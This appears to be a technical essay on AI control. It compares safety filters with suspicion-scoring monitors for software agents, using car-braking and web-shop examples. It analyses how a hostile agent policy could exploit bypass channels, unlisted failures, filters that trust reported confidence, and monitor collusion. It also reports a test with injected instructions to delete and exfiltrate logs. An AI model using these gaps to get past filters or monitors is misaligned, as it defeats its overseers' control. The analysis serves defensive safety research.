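One case for testing these premises outside robotics is a software agent with access to a company's code and servers. The agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and sends messages.

### Failures that someone has to list

The car's failure set contains only states where the gap is below zero. A filter built on it allows full braking in every state, so a hostile policy could brake to a stop on a motorway in front of a lorry. An ordinary policy would rarely do that, so the omission might go unnoticed for years. A hostile policy could cause any harm that the designers left out of the failure set.

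Some of the software agent's failures are easy to state, such as the loss of the customer database and all its backups. Others depend on what a program would do if someone ran it, such as code with a flaw that an outsider could exploit. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a limit on how well a guardrail can detect this second kind. They call a program dangerous if it computes the same function as some given dangerous program, even if the code is different. A guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks nothing else. No algorithm can be both, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

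The result is less damaging to safety filters than the paper's title suggests. The safety filter theorem requires only soundness, and a monitor that rejected every program would be sound. The result rules out a least-restrictive filter for an agent that can write and run any program, but it leaves open how much useful work a sound filter could allow. Franco and Gershenson also show that strict limits on an agent's memory and running time make its safety decidable in principle. Even then the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general.

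Their definition of danger also leaves out where a program runs. A program that deletes every file does no harm if it runs on a scratch copy. Designers can instead define failure by an action's effects on particular systems, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) does for agents that modify orders, issue refunds and change accounts. The agent proposes a call, and a separate program checks it against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The verdict can depend on earlier actions, the company's records and what the customer has seen. The proof establishes that the program admits only calls the written policy allows, but the people who write the policy still have to think of every refund it should forbid.

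### Knowing the state

Sensor errors alone do not break the car's guarantee, as long as they never exceed the limits the filter allows for. If the instruments can be wrong by up to a metre of distance and half a metre per second of speed, the filter tests the worst state consistent with the readings. At an indicated 20 m/s, it then stops the cruising at 29.3 metres instead of 27.

The software agent's state would include the contents of every file and database it can reach, and any running programs, permissions and scheduled jobs. Anything the agent leaves behind that could matter later belongs in the state, just as the car's speed does. No filter can read all of this, and part of it is on other organisations' computers.

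*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the agent's full history with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. The paper's simulated file system uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. The method assumes that, given these facts and the next action, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of what happens next.

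Baheri and Wei tested this assumption on their logs by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one. It did not help in any of the 15 state-action combinations with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 combinations. They point out that such a test can refute a choice of facts but cannot prove it correct. This limitation matters more for a hostile policy, which may produce sequences that no log contains.

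They also calculate how much a small violation raises the bound on the risk. If the history can shift the probabilities of the next state by at most *h*, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the bound over *T* steps rises by at most *Th*/2. In a task of ten calls, an *h* of 0.02 could add ten percentage points, a large increase for a discrepancy that would be hard to detect.

### Bounding what else can happen

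The car's filter assumes that the road allows braking of at least 8 m/s², and it needs some limit on disturbances to be usable. Hsu and colleagues note that a model in which disturbances can take the system from any state to any other fits every possible record. Under that model, a disturbance could put the car into the wall from anywhere, so no state would be safe and the filter could never approve a start.

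For the software agent, disturbances include network faults, other employees' edits and what recipients do with a message. Baheri and Wei require a list of every possible result of each call, though not the probabilities. Including impossible results only makes the filter more cautious, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee. Such a list is feasible for the six tools in their simulation but seems infeasible for arbitrary commands on a live server.

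Another option is to train a model to predict the results. *SafeMCP* (2026) does this and acknowledges that its look-ahead filter can miss a risk when the prediction is incomplete. In one example, the filter overlooked an ambiguity in the results of a search for a guest. A second check, on the actual request to send an email, stopped the agent from sending a sensitive access history to the wrong person. That check doesn't restore a guarantee about what happens after an action.

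The worst-case theorem allows for any disturbance within its bounds, so it covers a hostile policy with accomplices only if the other agents' actions stay within those bounds. Suppose two of the braking cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s and each filter treats the other car as parked. Both start to brake when they are about 27 metres apart, but together they need 50 metres to stop. Franco and Gershenson prove that software agents that are safe on their own can similarly be unsafe in combination. A company that runs many agents on the same servers would have to include the other agents in each filter's model.

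### The fallback and the starting point

The filter relies on the car's brakes, and a hostile policy could weaken them without coming near a wall, for example by riding them down a long hill until they overheated. A filter that tracks only gap and speed would not detect this. Designers would have to add brake temperature to the state, or assume the weakest braking that any use of the car could produce.

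The obvious fallback for a software agent is to stop. Baheri and Wei assume a HALT action that hands control to a person and ends the task safely from any state that is not already a failure. On a live system, stopping is less certain to be safe. If the agent stops halfway through moving a database, customers may lose their service, and programs it started may keep running. A stronger fallback would also end those programs, withdraw the agent's permissions and restore files from backups the agent cannot reach. But no fallback can bring back data that has already left the company, so the filter has to block the message that would send it.

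In the analysis by Wan and colleagues, the fallback's guarantee also requires that every earlier check by the filter was correct. One wrongly admitted action could therefore cause harm and leave the system in a state where the fallback no longer works.

The premise of a safe start fails if someone switches on the car's filter when the car is 20 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s. The software equivalent is adding a filter to servers where an unfiltered agent has already been working. A safe start is probably the easiest of the six premises for a company to meet, since the company can often rebuild the agent's workspace from a trusted copy before each task.

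### No way around the filter

The theorem assumes that the filter's output is the action that takes effect. Wan and colleagues state this as an explicit *no-bypass* assumption, meaning that the policy has no other channel to the machine. In the car, the throttle and brakes must take commands only from the filter. If one command in a hundred reached the throttle unchecked, a hostile policy would need 100 attempts on average to get a harmful command through.

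A filter's own rules can also create a bypass. Wan and colleagues describe a filter that skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence, which a hostile policy would always do. A filter can safely use the policy's suggestions only to narrow the set of actions it accepts.

The assumption is harder to meet in software because the filter is itself a program, which an agent with broad permissions may be able to alter. Operators can run the filter on a separate machine that holds all the passwords, so that the agent's requests do nothing until the filter forwards them. They also need to check what an approved action can trigger. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools does not limit an agent's computations if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.

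*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) addresses this by limiting what the agent's programs can do. The agent writes its code in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could use access rights it does not hold or leak information from computations meant to be self-contained. These rules apply even if the model writing the code is misaligned. The paper reports no significant loss of performance on two standard sets of agent tasks. The compiler's check is sound in Franco and Gershenson's sense for the access rights it covers, provided the compiler is correct and the agent has no other way to run code. A hostile agent could still misuse the rights it legitimately holds.

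Monitoring protocols rely on the no-bypass assumption as much as filters do, because the monitoring model cannot assign a suspicion score to an action that never reaches it.

### What is left for a software agent

Baheri and Wei show how much of the guarantee designers can keep by working on a smaller problem. Their certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent makes an irreversible harmful call within a set number of steps. The bound holds for every controller that takes only the actions the filter permits, so operators can replace the model without a new proof.

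The method obtains the bound by estimating from logs what each call does in each state, then assuming the worst probabilities that the data can't rule out. If the logs don't contain enough examples of an action in a given state, the method treats any result on the list as possible. The filter for the simulated file system was built from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter that used the estimated probabilities directly certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The cautious filter, which forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and action, also certified zero risk, and the adversary never succeeded against it.

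They then put the same filter around the scripted agent and six versions of open language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the company's logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the largest model caused harm in 31 of those 39 episodes. With the filter, none of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 total episodes.

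None of the language models was looking for weaknesses in the filter, so they test only whether it stops mistakes and injected instructions. The scripted adversary is better evidence about hostile policies because it chose the worst permitted action at every step. But its world had only four facts and six tools, and *write* counted as a single action whatever the agent wrote. Baheri and Wei require the action or the state to record every detail that affects safety. For an agent that writes software, those details include the contents of the file, and checking them brings back the problem that Franco and Gershenson prove no algorithm can fully solve.

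### Operating domains and policies that leave them

Every guarantee holds only under stated conditions, which engineers call the *operational design domain*, but a hostile policy helps to decide which conditions the system meets. If the car's proof covers only dry roads in the valley, the policy can drive up to an icy mountain pass, and every action on the way may satisfy the filter. Designers can prevent this by treating the edge of the domain as a failure, so that the filter stops the car before it leaves the valley. This doesn't help if a sudden frost ices the valley roads. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety standards already require automated systems to detect when they are approaching or leaving their domain and to begin a controlled manoeuvre that minimises the risk.

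For software agents, the reply is sound but greatly limits where the guarantee applies. People can describe the domain of an agent that handles refunds under written rules, so a filter could offer a real guarantee there. But a general programming agent with internet access is useful largely because nobody has to specify in advance what it will encounter.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

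A probabilistic guarantee, unlike a worst-case one, allows failure with some small probability δ, given assumptions about how likely each disturbance is. With a hostile policy, it also matters which policies δ applies to. Suppose the car's grip sensor gives a false reading on one road in a thousand. An ordinary driver who picks roads roughly at random will rarely take that road, and tests with such drivers would support a δ of about 0.1%. A hostile driver who knew about the fault could take that road on every trip. Wan and colleagues similarly criticise statistical methods calibrated on the behaviour of one nominal policy, because on their own these methods provide no guarantee for other policies. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this weakness because it takes the worst case over all permitted behaviour and uses probabilities only for the environment's response.

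The guarantees also differ in duration, since the safety filter theorem covers all future time and Baheri and Wei's bound covers only one task. In a second simulation, an agent moves on a grid with a hazard in the middle, and the exact chance that the worst permitted policy reaches the hazard is 0.9% per task. Even a risk this small can be too large for an agent that works all day, because over 100 independent tasks such a policy would have about a 60% chance of causing at least one failure.

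### When a network replaces the value function

The theorem does not cover a filter that uses a neural network to approximate the safety value function. Suppose the network is wrong in one of every 10,000 states. An ordinary policy may seldom reach such a state, but a hostile one could search for it and steer the system there. A hostile policy also undermines statistical guarantees for learned filters, because the conditions in use would no longer resemble those in testing.

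Hsu and colleagues suggest a way to keep the network without trusting it. Engineers train it to act as the fallback, and before each action the filter simulates that fallback under all allowed disturbances. If the network has learned a poor manoeuvre, the fallback fails in simulation and the filter rejects the proposed action. This restores the worst-case guarantee, but it makes the filter somewhat more cautious and requires a reliable model of the dynamics.

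No such model exists for software agents in general. A language model that judges another model's actions is therefore like a learned value function with no simulation to check it. Trials can measure how often it errs on attacks researchers have tried, but can't establish that it will catch every harmful action.

### Filters in functional-safety standards

Standards for functional safety, such as IEC 61508 for industrial systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, require manufacturers to demonstrate that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. They do not require proof that failure is impossible. Hess and colleagues express the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

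*A* = *R* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃

*R* is how often the system behaves hazardously, and *P*₁ is the probability that this leads to a critical event. *P*₂ is the probability that nothing can then bring the event under control, and *P*₃ is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. For the car, the hazardous behaviour might be failing to slow down, and the critical event might be a wall ahead.

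A safety filter mainly reduces *P*₂, in theory to zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, since sensors are noisy and designers know the real disturbances only approximately. Engineers must still identify the hazards and define the operating domain beforehand, and proving that a set is safe can take as much effort as validating the original controller.

The possible benefit is less testing. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to reach commonly required levels of safety. One proof about a safe set might cover whole classes of situations, although they say how much testing this would avoid is still an open question. Recent guidance on AI in safety-critical systems also supports the basic design. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 describe monitoring a learned component, keeping it within set limits and providing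 a backup that may contain no AI.

The standards address malfunctions, inadequate design and foreseeable misuse, and a controller that seeks to cause harm fits none of these well. Suppose the acceptable rate of severe harm is once in 100 million hours and an ordinary controller behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours. The three probabilities must then multiply to no more than one in 100,000. If a hostile controller proposed a hazardous action every tenth of a second, it would do so 36,000 times an hour, and the product could be no more than about one in 3.6 trillion. The controller could also wait until the sensors were least reliable, so engineers could not estimate the probabilities from ordinary driving. A worst-case proof avoids these estimates because it holds however often the controller proposes a hazardous action.

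## How each approach decides that an action is dangerous

Every safety filter tests whether the system could still avoid failure after a proposed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes the aim as staying out of "no-win scenarios", in which later failures may be inescapable. A monitoring protocol instead tests whether the action looks like an attempt to do harm.

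The two tests often give the same result. For example, an agent that proposes to erase a company's customer database and all its backups fails both. The results differ when an action looks helpful but makes failure certain, or looks suspicious but leaves every harm avoidable.

### Five removals and a $50 budget

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues tested a filter for language models partly in a simulated web shop. A customer's cart holds up to ten items. The agent may remove five of them before checkout, and the order must not cost more than $50.

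Suppose the items cost $30, $25, $20, $18, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8 and $6, for a total of $153. If the agent removes the five most expensive items, the rest cost $45, which is $5 under the budget.

Now suppose the agent starts by removing the $6 item. The total falls to $147, which looks like progress. But the agent has only four removals left, and even if it removes the items at $30, $25, $20 and $18, the order still costs $54. The first removal therefore made failure certain.

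The same calculation for each possible first removal gives this table:

| First item removed | Lowest total still reachable | Margin under the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $30, 25, 20, 18 or 15 | $45 | $5 |
| $12 | $48 | $2 |
| $10 | $50 | $0 |
| $9 | $51 | −$1 |
| $8 | $52 | −$2 |
| $6 | $54 | −$4 |

After seven of the ten first removals, the cart can still be brought within budget. The last column gives the value of the safety value function after each removal, in dollars. The function counts the cart's total only at checkout because the cart starts over budget.

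A checker that looked only for orders over $50 at checkout would allow any first four removals. If the agent removed the $6 item and then the $30, $25 and $20 items, six items worth $72 would remain. Only then would the checker raise an alarm, and it would reject every remaining choice, since removing even the $18 item would leave $54. Pandya and colleagues point out the same weakness in guardrails trained on immediate outcomes, which can't detect critical states early enough for recovery.

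A person looking for signs of ill will would do no better. Removing a $6 item lowers the bill, as the customer wanted, and a careless agent would be just as likely to do it as one trying to make the order fail. Removing the $30 item might look worse, especially if it was the one thing the customer really wanted, but the budget would still be easy to meet.

### Values, simulations and critics

Hsu and colleagues sort most monitors into two types. A *value-based* monitor evaluates a function that encodes which states or actions are safe. A *rollout-based* monitor predicts what the system would do next and checks the prediction.

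For the shop, a computer can work out the value function completely. The order of the removals doesn't matter, so there are only 638 possible carts, counting from the full one to those with five items gone. Of the 252 carts with five items gone, three cost $50 or less, and these are safe. The computer works backwards from them, marking a cart as safe if some removal leads to a safe cart, and finds 64 safe carts in total. In these, the agent has removed any number of the four most expensive items, at most one of the items priced at $15, $12 and $10, and nothing else. The monitor can then check any proposal by looking up the resulting cart in a table of the safe ones.

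The rollout-based monitor simulates the proposed removal and then lets a fallback policy choose the rest, so it needs no such table. If the fallback always removes the most expensive item left, the monitor passes the same seven first removals as the table, because no other policy could do better. If the fallback always removed the cheapest item left, the simulated order would cost at least $90 even if the $30 item were removed first, so the monitor would reject all ten proposals, although seven are safe.

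Simulation takes more work when the outcome of an action is uncertain. If each removal could turn out in two ways, four simulated removals would have up to 16 endings, and every one would have to stay within budget. Engineers usually compute a *forward-reachable set* instead of listing the endings one by one. This set contains every state the system might reach under the fallback, and engineers check that the whole set avoids failure and ends up inside a known safe set.

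Both types of monitor require a model of what each action does, which is rarely available for software agents. A *critic* is a neural network that estimates safety from experience instead. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training a policy by trial and error behind a learned filter, explains why a critic should score actions and not just states. The safety value function *V* scores states, so a monitor that uses it must first predict the next state. An action-value function *Q* scores the action directly:

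*Q*(*x*, *u*) = min { *g*(*x*⁺), max over *u*⁺ of *Q*(*x*⁺, *u*⁺) }

Here *x*⁺ is the state after action *u*, *u*⁺ is the action after that, and *g* is the margin. *Q* is −4 for removing the $6 item. The training algorithm can take *x*⁺ from records of what happened, and after training the filter can score a proposal without predicting anything.

Training repeats this update until the scores settle, and standard algorithms settle reliably only if the update gives slightly less weight to the future. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a discounted version:

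*Q*(*x*, *u*) = (1 − γ) *g*(*x*⁺) + γ min { *g*(*x*⁺), max over *u*⁺ of *Q*(*x*⁺, *u*⁺) }

The discount factor γ is set to 0.99, and this discounting can reverse the filter's decision. Suppose an agent manages an account with $10 in it and no income, and failure means going overdrawn. The agent signs up for an $11 charge that it cannot cancel. If the charge arrives nine steps later, a perfectly trained critic scores the sign-up at about −0.05 and the filter blocks it. If the charge arrives ten steps later, the score is about +0.05 and the filter allows it, although the overdraft is just as certain. Raising γ to 0.999 moves this reversal from ten steps to 96.

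*FAITH* treats a passing score as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because the discount and the network's errors both affect the score.

How fast a critic learns depends on what information about failure its designers give it. Hsu and colleagues note that critics trained only on whether a failure occurred learn slowly, because most actions give them no information, and that they must experience failures to learn at all. Causing failures is impractical on a real robot, but engineers can use a good simulator or records of past accidents. A margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, also lets the critic learn from near misses. In the shop, orders of $51 and $108 both fail, but the margin shows that the first was nearly right.

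Some systems also have to learn the margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters for robots whose observations are too complex for a hand-written formula. Engineers label observations that show a failure and train a classifier on them. The classifier's output serves as the margin. A second network, the *world model*, predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change, and the critic learns from these predictions. A negative value is still meant to show that failure is unavoidable, but that conclusion now depends on the classifier, the world model and the critic all being right.

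Danger is easier to predict over a shorter period. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains several critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a limited number of future steps. It gives extra weight to the most pessimistic prediction, so disagreement among the critics counts as danger. The paper reports fewer catastrophic failures when the robot was pushed, its actions were noisy or the terrain changed.

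A short horizon suits a robot that is about to stumble, but it would work poorly for the shop. If the critic's horizon extended only three removals beyond the proposed one, it would not reach checkout at the first removal, so the critic would approve removing the $6 item. At the next step, the critic would reject all nine remaining choices.

### What a suspicion score measures

A monitoring model can give an action a suspicion score without a margin, value function or list of failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating the untrusted model much like an untrusted insider, such as an employee with legitimate access who may misuse it. An auditor reviewing such an employee's work considers whether each step serves the task, whether it touches anything the task doesn't require, and whether the stated reason makes sense. A monitoring model can apply the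 same judgement to far more actions than people could read.

Judging actions by suspicion has an advantage over judging them by recoverability, because it can catch failures that nobody listed in advance. The shop's filter protects only the budget. If the agent changed the delivery address to a stranger's, the filter would allow it because the order would cost no more than before. A monitoring model might well flag the change.

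The monitor's rating also gives operators information about an agent's policy. Suppose the agent copies a file of passwords into its own working folder for no apparent reason. A filter would allow this and do nothing further, because the company can still delete the copy. If a monitor flagged the same action, operators would have reason to inspect everything else the agent had done that week.

The suspicion score, however, has no natural unit. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show how close the system is to harm, and there may be no calculation to settle a disagreement between two monitors, whereas the shop's −$4 can be checked by hand. The score is still useful for ranking actions, and trials can show how often harmless and harmful actions exceed a given threshold.

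Those trials measure one monitor on one kind of evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) deals with monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Detection depends on the monitor's ability, whether it colludes with the model it checks, and how well it resists plausible rationalisations, which can mislead it even if nobody intended them to. The paper treats the rate at which the monitor detects harmful behaviour as the final measure, since clear and honest-looking reasoning doesn't help if the monitor misses the harm.

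### Harm that is complete in one step

In the shop case, judging actions by recoverability gave a warning four steps before checkout, while judging them by suspicion gave none. Suspicion has the advantage when the danger is a leaked secret.

Suppose a software agent repairing a company's billing code finds the password to the payment system and puts it in a draft email to an outside address. The company is as safe as before until the agent sends the email, because the agent can still discard the draft. After it sends the email, no later action can undo the leak. The braking car's margin shrank gradually as it approached the wall, whereas here the margin stays large until the action that causes the failure.

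A filter could still block the email, since the next state would be in the failure set, but it would first have to detect that the text contains a secret. Looking further ahead doesn't help with that. The password might be in the middle of a long error log that the agent attached to a request for technical help. A monitoring model may detect the leak better if it can read the log and use the fact that the task gave no reason to write to anyone outside.

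Ju and colleagues observe that failures in robot learning rarely happen in an instant and usually develop over several steps, as the robot enters unfamiliar states. This is why look-ahead works well in robotics. Software agents can cause harm either instantly or over several steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, partly to find out how risky the agents' actions were. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending messages to external recipients.

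One-step harms may be rare in ordinary use, but a tiny fraction of millions of actions can still be a large number. The study also describes agents doing what their users wanted, whereas an agent trying to cause harm might prefer the few actions that nobody can reverse.

### When the evidence does not settle the matter

The shop's filter could read every price, but most checkers work under partial observation. Wan and colleagues prove in their unreviewed draft that partial observation limits any such checker, however it decides.

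Suppose an agent proposes to delete last month's backup of a database to free space. The deletion does no harm if last night's backup is intact, but if last night's backup is corrupted, last month's is the only good copy. The filter can't open either file and can read only the log entry for last night's backup. If that backup is intact, the entry always reads "complete". If it is corrupted, the entry reads "error" 20% of the time and "complete" 80% of the time.

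The theorem relates three quantities:

- The *risk* is the chance that, in the dangerous situation, the filter's set of accepted actions contains an unsafe one.
- The *lost usefulness* is the chance that, in the harmless situation, the filter refuses the action that would have been safe.
- δ is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of anything the filter could observe. In the example, δ is 0.2, because an "error" entry has a probability of 0.2 in one situation and 0 in the other.

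If the action is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other, then:

risk + lost usefulness + δ ≥ 1

Suppose δ is 0.2 and the filter accepts the deletion 90% of the time when the new backup is intact, so the lost usefulness is 10%. The filter's decision depends only on the evidence and perhaps its own random choices, so its probability of accepting can differ by at most δ between an intact and a corrupted backup. It must therefore accept at least 70% of the time when the backup is corrupted. Accepting is an error in that case, so the risk is at least 0.7.

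A simple filter comes close to this limit. If it accepts nine out of ten requests when the log shows "complete", and none when it shows "error", it accepts 72% of the requests made when the new backup is corrupted. To bring the risk down to 1%, any filter using this evidence would have to refuse at least 79% of the harmless deletions.

The risk in the theorem is the probability of harm given the dangerous situation, here a corrupted backup, so a risk of 0.7 doesn't mean that the company will lose its data 70% of the time. If one new backup in 1,000 is corrupted and the agent's requests don't depend on which one, a risk of 0.7 means harm in 0.07% of requests. The rate could be higher with a hostile policy, which might know that the backup had failed and make its request that night.

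Better evidence lowers the limit. With ten independent checks, each as good as the log entry, δ would rise to about 0.89, and the theorem would allow a risk below 1%. The obvious rule, which accepts the deletion if all ten checks read "complete", would still be wrong for 11% of corrupted backups. If every available instrument gives the same readings in both situations, δ is zero however many checks the filter makes.

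Wan and colleagues say that a partly observed system can still be safe. The filter can restrict the agent to actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving the old backup to cheaper storage. Designers can make the dangerous situation impossible, for example with a backup system that doesn't finish until it has restored a test copy. Or the filter can switch to a fallback that is safe either way, in this case leaving the old file where it is. The theorem rules out only deciding at run time on evidence that can't show which situation the system is in.

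Restricting the agent to actions that are safe in every possible situation gives it less freedom. In the shop, suppose the site may or may not add a $3 delivery charge at checkout, and the filter can't tell which. It has to keep the cart's total to $47 or less, so it no longer lets the agent remove the $12 or $10 item first, which leaves five choices instead of seven. If the filter could read the delivery terms and they showed no charge, it would allow all seven again. In this design, better information makes the filter less restrictive, and the order stays within budget either way.

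The evidence for dangerous and safe actions can also differ in a way that no practical checker could detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Good and bad intent with the same evidence

Wan and colleagues write about the states of a system and do not discuss intent, but the theorem suggests an inference about monitoring protocols that they don't draw. Let the two situations be that the untrusted model is well-meaning and that it is hostile. Suppose the model proposes the same action in both, after the same record of earlier steps and with the same written reasoning. Then δ is zero, and a check that approves 90% of the well-meaning model's proposals must also approve 90% of the hostile model's, however capable the monitoring model is.

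*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) supports part of this inference. It shows that if two hypotheses about a model's aims predict the same probabilities for everything an evaluator can observe, no rule based on observed behaviour can tell them apart. Passing a test then shows only that the model is one of those that behave well under the test's conditions. Distinguishing between these models would take other evidence, such as signals from inside the model. Santos-Grueiro still considers such tests useful for finding faults and measuring how a model behaves under the conditions they cover.

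A checker cannot tell whether a model intends harm if the evidence is the same either way. But it can ignore intent if it only has to decide whether failure is still avoidable, as the braking car's filter does.

In the shop, a well-meaning agent and a hostile one might both begin by removing the $10 item. This leaves no slack, but the budget is still reachable, so the filter allows either agent's removal. If the hostile agent then proposes the $6 item, the filter rejects it.

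This way around the theorem works only if the checker has information about the rest of the state. The company's servers are in a different state when the program has a hidden flaw than when it doesn't, even if the checker can't distinguish them. Installing the program is safe only in the state without the flaw, so the theorem limits a safety filter as much as a monitoring model.

Identical evidence is an extreme case. A program that leaks data has to differ somewhere from one that doesn't, and a capable enough monitor may find the difference. The inference is most relevant to early steps that harmful and honest plans share, such as reading the documentation or listing the files.

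### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a monitor with good evidence produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 5 of which are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 4.5 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct.

The 1% false alarm rate matters much more here than the 90% detection rate. If the monitor caught every harmful action but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. With 90% detection, it could flag only about one harmless action in 2,200 for half of its alarms to be correct. A monitor with 90% detection also has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five harmful actions, if its errors are independent.

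A person who needs five minutes to inspect each flag would spend almost nine hours on 104 flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent: one sends its human reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends five hundred. The second guard's false alarms use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous action. In the paper's model of a reviewer who tires, safety is highest when the guard sends only some of the actions. The paper did not test real people, so the best number for an actual team remains unknown.

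A second monitor can reduce the review load. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that a cheap monitor read everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive one. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag about five of the 104 actions, four of them harmful. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the second monitor will often flag the same unusual but harmless actions as the first. If it flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, only about one in six of the remaining flags would be correct.

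Base rates don't affect an exact filter like the shop's, because it blocks only removals that would put the budget out of reach. A learned critic with a 1% error rate would have the same problem as a monitoring model and would interfere with about 100 harmless actions. Each mistake may be less of a burden, however. For example, nobody needs to investigate when a filter wrongly brakes a car for a tenth of a second.

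### Single actions and histories

The web page in the simulated shop displays the number of removals left. Without that number, the filter would make mistakes even if it could see every price. For example, the $72 cart holds items priced at $18, $15, $12, $10, $9 and $8. With one removal left, the agent cannot meet the budget, but with two it could bring the total down to $39. If the page didn't show the number, both the page and the proposed click would look the same in the two cases, even though the correct verdicts differ because of how many clicks came before.

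The state therefore has to include the remaining items and the number of removals left, but not the order of the removals. Hsu and colleagues use the term *sufficient statistic* for a compact record of everything needed for the decision.

Nobody knows a sufficient statistic for the work of a general software agent. A monitoring model can instead read the record of earlier steps, which keeps details that no engineer thought to include. Pandya and colleagues' filter similarly uses an encoding of a fixed number of recent observations and actions, which could be as many as the language model can read at once. The encoding leaves out anything older, even if it still matters.

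Judging each action separately also leads to more false alarms as tasks grow longer. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a harmless task of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag. If operators inspected only tasks with three or more flags, they would look at about 8% of the harmless ones. This threshold could catch a plan that needs many suspicious steps, but it would miss an agent that behaves normally for 99 steps and emails a password on the hundredth, so operators would still have to stop some single actions immediately. Wan and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong approval can also grow as a policy makes repeated proposals.

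A filter can get some of the missing warning about leaks from the agent's history. If it records whether the agent has read a secret during the task and whether the agent can send messages outside the company, designers can treat any state in which both are true as a failure. The filter would then stop an agent with access to email from opening the password file, or from gaining access to email after opening the file. It would act before the agent wrote a suspicious message, and it would not have to recognise the password in the text. However, it would also stop an honest agent that needed the password to repair the billing code and needed email to tell a customer that the repair was done.

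## What happens after an action is stopped

When a checker stops an action, the system still has to do something. A safety filter applies its fallback or a nearby action that passes the monitor. A monitoring protocol edits the action, samples another one, refuses it or asks a person. Any of these responses can prevent one harm and still leave the system at risk of another, so each needs the same test as the action it replaces, which is whether the system can still avoid failure afterwards.

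### Switching to a fallback

Switching to the fallback policy helps only if the fallback works from the present state. *Model predictive shielding* checks this one step earlier, before the fallback is needed. The filter needs a fallback and a small set of known safe states that the fallback never leaves. For the car approaching the wall, the fallback can be full braking, and the safe set can be all states where the car is parked short of the wall.

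At each control step, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. It simulates the fallback from the resulting state, for a fixed number of further steps.
3. If the simulated system never fails and ends in the known safe set, the filter passes the action.
4. Otherwise it applies the fallback.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 28 metres from the wall, and the nominal policy proposes to hold its speed. In the simulation, the car travels 2 metres, brakes over the next 25 metres and stops 1 metre short of the wall, so the filter allows the action. One step later the gap is 26 metres and the policy proposes the same action. This time the simulated car needs 27 metres to stop and hits the wall, so the filter brakes.

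When the filter rejects a proposed action, it applies full braking instead. It doesn't have to search for a way to stop, because the previous check already simulated full braking from exactly this state and found that the car would stop in time. The filter passes an action only after testing a fallback that can follow it.

If the designers can't predict the car's motion exactly, the filter computes the forward-reachable set one step at a time. Let *X*₀ contain only the current state *x*. Then:

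*X*₁ = { *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) for every allowed *d* }

*X*ₖ₊₁ = { *f*(*y*, π(*y*), *d*) for every *y* in *X*ₖ and every allowed *d* }

Here *u* is the proposed action and π is the fallback. The action passes if none of these sets contains a failure and the last one lies entirely within the known safe set. Suppose full braking slows the car at between 6 and 8 m/s², depending on the road's grip. If the car cruises for one step from a gap of 40 metres and then brakes, it will stop between 4.7 and 13 metres short of the wall, so the action passes. From a gap of 34 metres, the possible stopping points run from 7 metres short of the wall to 1.3 metres beyond it, so the filter rejects the action, although it would have been safe on a dry road.

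A fixed fallback can make the filter needlessly strict. With gentle braking as the fallback, for example, the filter stopped the car's cruising at 52 metres. Hsu and colleagues describe a family of filters, based on *tube model predictive control*, that search for a new plan at every step. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, and the rest must lead to a known safe set with enough margin for disturbances. Such a filter could find the full-braking plan itself and let the car cruise for longer. If it finds no plan at some step, it can continue with the previous step's plan.

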